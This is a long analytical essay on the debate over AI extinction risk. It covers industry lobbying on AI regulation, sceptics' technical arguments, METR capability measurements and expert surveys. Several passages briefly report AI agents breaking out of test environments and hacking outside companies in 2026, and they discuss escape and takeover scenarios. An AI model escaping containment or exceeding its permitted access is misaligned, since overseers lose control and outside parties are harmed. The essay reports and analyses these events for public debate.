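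Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed that OpenAI had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. The company made its main argument in a white paper it sent to officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023), though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. Like Microsoft and Google, OpenAI wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, not on those that build general models.

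OpenAI largely got what it wanted in the draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* describes how the draft did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of requirements for "foundation models", a category OpenAI had encouraged. A Commission official quoted by International Business Times said that OpenAI had worried about overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

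Altman could defend both positions, since GPT-3 was not capable of escaping human control and he wanted licences for far more capable systems. But OpenAI was asking for a strict rule that no legislature was close to passing, while seeking a lighter version of one that was nearly law. The lighter version may also have been worse for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer who builds a general system and a specialist who adapts it. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer has less reason to work on safety if it expects the specialist to make up any shortfall. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together.

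*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as an example of regulatory capture. If so, it was the opposite of the capture LeCun and Ng described, because OpenAI was using its influence to loosen the rules on itself.

### Who opposed SB 1047

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a clearer test. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors, but they would not have needed a licence. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack.

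| Company or owner | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Rules should be federal, and engineers and companies might leave California |
| Meta | Opposed | Developers would be answerable for what others did with open-weight models |
| Andreessen Horowitz (Andreessen's firm) | Opposed | Harm to start-ups and open-weight models |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Early drafts dictated precautions in too much detail |
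| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Backed it | The state should regulate AI like any other product that may endanger the public |

Google opposed the bill too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wrote that much of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might". Anthropic's support was lukewarm. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's argument that safety testing was still immature, which was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The company asked for changes that would have made the bill weaker as well as less detailed. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them. OpenAI had made a similar argument in Brussels.

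OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill was milder than the licence its chief executive had requested 15 months earlier. This counts against the view that the companies wanted regulation, but their defenders can overstate it. The bill exempted nearly every start-up, so it would have given OpenAI no advantage over small rivals, and opposing it does not show how OpenAI would treat a law that did. A company can also gain from sounding responsible in general while fighting each particular bill. And opposing a law does not prove that a company would lose by it. Large banks lobbied against much of the Dodd-Frank Act, and if Andreessen is right, they gained from it anyway.

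The opponents raised a valid concern about open-weight models. A start-up that spent $1 million adapting one of Meta's models would have had no duties under the bill, but if Meta had stopped releasing models for fear of being sued, the start-up would have had no new ones to adapt. No one knows how many releases the bill would have prevented.

### What 17 interviews found

Most lobbying happens in private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who see some of it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and experts at research and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence that interviewees raised most often:

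| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding researchers or promoting congenial ones | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
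| Media capture: influence over the press | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One pointed out that AI developers did not yet have profitable products to protect, and the other that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The interviewees said lobbyists talked about beating China and protecting innovation. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

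A former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would avoid new costs and their competitors would have to meet the same standards. Several interviewees thought companies had prepared for this by publishing voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which legislators then used as a starting point.

Seventeen interviews cannot measure how often any of this happens, and they ended before the fight over SB 1047 began. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, but the United States had very little AI policy at the time. The conditions for capture were present. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who rush to protect the public from a technology they do not understand will turn for advice to the companies that do. Wei and colleagues cite one count in which industry employed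 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

### Sacks and Clark

By 2025 the accusation had reached the White House. That spring Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Amodei publicly opposed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts how the measure failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047 that California then passed.

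On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

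Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This does not answer the charge, because a company can agree with a government on most things and still try to capture its regulators. Amodei addressed the charge more directly a week later, noting that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would hardly burden start-ups (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

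Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. State legislators introduced more than a thousand bills on AI in 2025, and most of them had nothing to do with catastrophe. And Clark was interested in regulation before Anthropic existed. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI developers. Clark had commercial interests then too, because he worked at OpenAI, but he can't have invented the view to help Anthropic.

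The former staffer's theory fits better than Sacks's. SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic had done since 2023, so the law required little new of Anthropic while making its competitors do the same. The advantage was small because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published plans, and the public may benefit from a law that stops any of them from dropping theirs. When a company's interest coincides with the public's, its support for a law is not evidence of which one motivated it.

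### Election money and the Pentagon

Political spending is harder to explain as a gesture. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised, chiefly by Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Birhane and colleagues say such money is meant to promote "industry-friendly policies". Meta set up its own groups. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress.

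If OpenAI's leaders had wanted safety laws to keep out competitors, Brockman would have been funding candidates like Bores. Leading the Future says it wants national rules to replace a patchwork of state laws. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but that distinction did not satisfy everyone when employees began to press their companies about political spending. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donation put Anthropic on the side with less money and against the party in power, though Sacks might still call it buying favourable rules.

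Anthropic risked more in its dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Neither gave way, and in early 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors and a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours.

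The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The injunction is temporary, so it did not settle the dispute.

A company that treated its principles purely as marketing would probably have signed. The refusal brought some publicity, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep a stated limit. It is not direct evidence about the extinction warnings, because the dispute was about what people might do with Claude, not whether Claude might escape their control. It also shows how little influence Anthropic had over the government that Sacks accused it of manipulating, though that does not rule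 out an attempt at regulatory capture.

### People with nothing to sell

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which "does not fit this conspiracy theory". Bengio is a university professor. The companies did not invent the fear, since Wiener and Good gave their warnings decades before chatbots were sold.

This clears Hinton of a profit motive, but LeCun had not accused him of one. LeCun told him that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research under lock and key. Andreessen's theory also includes sincere believers, whom he calls "Baptists." A company can repeat an old, sincere warning when that is useful, so the argument's age and its proponents' independence don't rule out exploitation. The companies' actions are better evidence, and most of the companies worked for weaker rules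 in Brussels and Sacramento.

Andreessen claimed that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", so readers should discount what they say. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in AI companies. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes his lobbyists falsely telling officials that researchers had solved the problem of understanding how AI models work. LeCun's employer, Meta, had built its AI strategy on open models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes, and Transformer counted thirty lobbyists working for the company. Wei and colleagues remark that accusations of capture often come from companies that stand to gain from making them.

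## The case that the danger is overestimated, and how it has fared

Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued on technical or institutional grounds that people overestimate the danger from AI. Events up to December 2026 have tested several of their premises.

### LeCun's dead end

LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end, and he left Meta to build an alternative at a start-up called AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In LeCun's view, learning to predict the next word teaches a model how people describe the world but not how the world works. To plan, a system needs a "world model" that predicts how each possible action would change a situation. LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, and understands gravity and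 everyday objects much better.

He has also argued that errors accumulate. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. If every step has a chance *e* of causing an error that can't be corrected, the chance that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Language models would therefore be unable to complete long projects.

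The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that corrected 99% of its mistakes would get through the same 10,000 steps about 90% of the time. A more general reply is that LeCun's argument applies to only one method. Companies can add whatever is missing, as LeCun is trying to do, so at most he has shown that language models alone will not lead to superintelligence.

The evaluator METR gives AI models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27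 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though they changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal proportional increases in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But even a 12-hour horizon is far longer than a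 system could reach if its errors accumulated as LeCun's formula predicts.

Mathematics is a harsher test of that formula, because one false step ruins a proof. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, when the table is large. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with versions that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also made with AI that month. Both problems had been unsolved, so the AI systems could not have copied these proofs from a textbook.

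LeCun has adjusted his claim accordingly. In Seoul in October, he said that AI outside mathematics and software only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, according to the journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The exception is large, because much of AI research is mathematics and software, and the argument for recursive self-improvement depends on AI being good at those.

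His point about the physical world has held up better. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) that he said at the same event that AI can prove theorems, but robots still fail at chores a ten-year-old can do without training. This is a real reason to doubt that AI could soon do without people, because it would need them to keep the power stations running. It is much less reassuring about hacking or persuasion, which don't require physical skill.

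LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system could appear suddenly, and that with proper standards AI would be safer to build than jet aircraft. Forlini (2026) records how confident he is in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if everyone else survives them. And if Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, gradual progress in ability does not guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. As Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun attributed the summer's incidents of agents breaking out of their test environments to leaky containment, which may explain how the agents got out but not why they tried to.

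### Work that nobody can mark automatically

METR's longest tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, while requests at work often have neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how agents perform in their own offices. He used a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the test-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies a real-world task length of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

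Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. If the agents failed because of task length, the two results would be inconsistent. An agent that fails at a steady rate and completes 12-minute tasks 80% of the time would complete three-hour tasks, which are 15 times as long, only 0.8^15 or about 4% of the time. Many failures must therefore have other causes, such as a vague request, missing access, or an impossible task. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would miss the 80% standard at every length. Naam's figure is thus a poor measure of ability, though a fair measure of how often employees don't get what they asked for.

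The agents' success rate varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed at least one human intervention. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that these were well-defined tasks done under human direction, and that people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

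Judgement is harder to train, because a developer cannot easily reward a good choice if it takes months to learn whether it was good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they had agents carry out open-ended research, and that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

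Some sceptics see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are open-ended. The gap exists, but AI is improving at both kinds of task. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Sceptics are right that AI lacks research judgement in 2026, but the claim that it cannot acquire any has weaker support than it did in 2025.

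### One chance in ten million

Ng objects that nobody has described a believable way for AI to kill everyone. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, a written statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, he wrote that most arguments for extinction "boil down to 'it could happen'", and that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. He cited psychologists' finding that people overestimate the chance of very unlikely disasters once they picture them. He wanted researchers to list the steps that a catastrophe would need, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, rather than average experts' opinions.

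He did this for extinction over the next hundred years. The last column shows what happens if someone more worried fills in the same form with invented numbers:

| Step | Ng's estimate | A more worried estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | 1% | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 10% |
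| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

Ng called his calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. People can use it to find where they disagree. The second step is the most doubtful, because its probability must be estimated as if the first had already happened. If a training method has produced one rogue system, other companies' systems, trained in much the same way, may well have the same fault and guard against it poorly. The calculation also covers only one route, and the total risk has to include the others.

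A very small estimate also depends on the reasoning being right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about scientific risk estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose Ng is 90% sure of his analysis and thinks the risk would be 1% if it were wrong. His overall estimate should then be about 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the figure in the table.

Ng justified his 0.1% figure by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 were far more advanced than the systems he had in mind. They showed no intent to kill anyone, so they do not refute his figure, but they undermine his reason for it because they show that a system can know what people want and still do something else.

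Ng wanted to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor, which can go into a car or a weapon. Governments regulate cars and weapons, he argued, and it would be silly to regulate motors by horsepower. He proposed stricter rules for dangerous uses and for products with many users. This approach suits most of the harms that worry Gebru, because they arise from how AI is used. A medical device, for example, needs testing whatever the size of the model inside it.

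The motor comparison fails for systems that act by themselves. Ng described a model still under test in a company's data centre as "essentially a piece of math", not yet an application. But OpenAI's agents broke out at that stage, when they had no customers. A company can also use a model to speed up its own AI research for months before selling it. Rules that apply only to finished products and depend on the number of users would cover neither case.

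Ng suggested that governments could treat the arrival of many cheap new cures made with AI as an early warning that a terrorist might soon use it to make a weapon. He thought drug companies would succeed first because they have far more resources. But drug companies have to run clinical trials, which take years, and a terrorist does not, so the warning could come too late.

Ng's timescale has also become dated. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), he opposed the six-month pause, arguing that it would make little difference on a "decades-long journey" to human-level AI. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete more than triples in six months.

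### How fast a technology spreads

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform society, but people adopt them through ordinary institutions and stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Their argument does not depend on AI ceasing to improve.

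Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include a hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders tested it. If AI spreads at that pace, people will see it fail in minor roles before they trust it with major ones, and will have time to correct it.

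*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't address the essay's argument. A better objection is that the companies building AI adopt it immediately in their own research. They don't need a regulator's approval, and their staff know the tools better than anyone. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will happen in that research, and hospitals' caution about adopting AI will not slow it down.

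METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that if the trend simply continued, full recursive self-improvement would be less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it, and METR said that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

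Whether a doubling becomes a tenfold increase depends on the work that AI cannot yet do. If agents did half of all research work instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other half. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the work. The weakness in judgement described above could therefore hold back self-improvement for a long time, or only until training removes it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most clearly with Mowshowitz on this point, and another year or two of measurements should narrow the disagreement.

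Even inside OpenAI, adoption is uneven. According to Fortune's account of the company's data, a few people are comfortable running many agents, while most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly". Elsewhere, the premise that adoption is slow mostly holds. Hundreds of millions of people tried ChatGPT within months, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Slow adoption gives less protection against misuse, because a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital that has not adopted it.

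In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor looked for points of agreement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that governments should prevent recursive self-improvement that outsiders are not monitoring. OpenAI's failure rates in November 2026 fit the prediction about routine tasks.

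### Where an extinction probability comes from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned what could support a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity". No past events are similar enough to count, the way an insurer counts accidents. There is also no theory for predicting what an advanced AI would do that is comparable to the physics astronomers use to work out the chance of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters normally earn trust in their judgement by making predictions that others can score.

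Scoring forecasts works badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance of that result, and the second's imply a 90% chance. The evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by only about two and a half to one, although their estimates differ tenfold. Extinction forecasts don't have even one such case to score. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

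Forecasts of AI's abilities, unlike estimates of extinction risk, can be checked against results. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had guessed METR's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model then reached about 12 hours so soon that she thought her guess was too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it had changed the tasks by then. No similar feedback will come for an extinction estimate of 10%, or for Ng's one in ten million. The objection therefore applies to reassuring numbers as much as to alarming ones, and surveying more experts does not supply the missing evidence.

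The obvious reply is that governments still have to decide what to do even if they refuse to estimate the risk, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small. Presidents have made decisions about nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its probability, and few people think they should have ignored the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor responded by looking for policies that make sense across the whole range of plausible estimates.

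That works only for measures with small downsides. Requiring companies to report dangerous behaviour is sensible whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. But on the simple count of lives used earlier, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the whole risk is 0.1% and achievable if it is 20%. The unreliable estimates are therefore an equally serious problem for anyone proposing a long pause and anyone sure that one would be a mistake. In 2026 researchers learned more about how models misbehave, which should change people's estimates, but they still have no agreed way to turn that knowledge into a probability.

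### Resilience instead of delay

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, were putting more weight on how powerful AI would become. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. They take the automation of AI research seriously, and measuring it is the first item on the agenda of their new research organisation, STABL. They also say existing institutions need serious reform, and they criticise people who only want to protect those institutions from disruption, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

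They still deny that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so they think the useful question is how to speed up trials without making them unsafe. They observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics assume that capability decides everything. This leads the executives to promise a century of progress in a few years and the critics to concentrate on slowing the growth of capability.

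Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace "can buy valuable time". But they give priority to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A pause at three American companies would do nothing about a model that criminals have already downloaded, and aligning one company's model does not prevent the misuse of another. Better-defended software, or hospitals that can run without their computers for a week, would help regardless of who built the attacking system. Such measures are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, so the case for them does not depend on the probability of extinction.

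Resilience also has limits, because people can recover from a blackout or a bad epidemic but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control. This will matter little to sceptics who think those outcomes very unlikely, but anyone who gives them a few per cent chance will want measures to prevent them.

The larger difficulty comes from the premise that Kapoor and colleagues have defended best, that organisations change slowly. If they do, they will also be slow to install defences, while capabilities keep improving quickly. If a hospital needs five years to replace its vulnerable software and an attack on that software becomes easy in two, a three-year delay in AI capabilities would give the hospital time to finish.

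## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that asking experts can produce a usable probability of extinction. Surveys can still show how many AI researchers take the danger seriously, a question on which both sides have made confident claims. Other studies have examined why experts disagree and whether argument or evidence reduces their disagreement.

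### What published researchers believe

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The November 2026 study *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion.

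Etzioni's 2016 poll asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked what the outcome might be. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, describing the topic vaguely and offering $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

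Nearly all of them estimated the chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three questions, at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
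| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the question about control should have drawn lower estimates than the general one. Instead, its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. The doubling exaggerates the difference, because people answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. But the means also differed by 3.2 points, and chance would seldom produce a gap that wide between groups this large. People seem to find a disaster easier to believe in when its cause is named, much as Ng had argued.

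The answer format also matters. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave the extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116, even though an occupation consists mostly of tasks.

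A separate experiment raises a more serious doubt. Researchers showed college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when the question was asked in an ordinary way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher numbers, not lower ones. That reply is reasonable, but it would be easy to test by giving AI researchers the same examples and answer format.

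Of the people invited, 85% did not answer. About 1,560 respondents, or 8% of everyone invited, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. This is enough to show that some researchers are worried, but we can conclude that most are only if those who did not answer have similar views to those who did. Grace has a stake in the answer, since she has argued for slowing AI, and the funder, Open Philanthropy, also pays for work on AI risk. The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and so had little reason to volunteer out of concern, also gave a median of 5%.

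Results from other surveys differ somewhat. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, 373 of whom answered a similar question about long-run effects. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

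Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a rival overtaking them. 35% preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower, while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Researchers in 2023 largely agreed on redirecting effort toward safety but were split on slowing down. Nobody has published a comparable survey taken since AI agents began breaking out of test environments.

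Sceptics can cite the same survey, in which 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently believe this and still put the chance of disaster at 5%, for instance if they think the public worries about the wrong AI systems.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

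In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts who dismiss the danger don't know the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference, and got 111 responses.

The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool. Respondents who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn AIs off and that the risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation. The clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, not separate camps of people. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such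 risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of the safety literature. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, although it is central to the argument that a machine would resist correction. Those who knew less about it were more likely to call the risks overstated. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

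Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the subject more than from disagreement. But worry could equally lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who consider the subject silly. Belonging to a community could also produce both. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended, where they would have encountered both the terminology and the concern.

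That small group of safety researchers might account for most of the pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6 and academics 3.3. If the safety researchers rated their knowledge of the term at 3.5 out of 4 and everyone else averaged 1.1, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even with no link between knowledge and opinion among everyone else.

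Field tried to separate these explanations with an experiment. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell on alignment, Joy's article from 2000, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine story that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed after any of the passages. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. But only 87 people finished this part, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Reading a few pages is also much less than knowing the literature.

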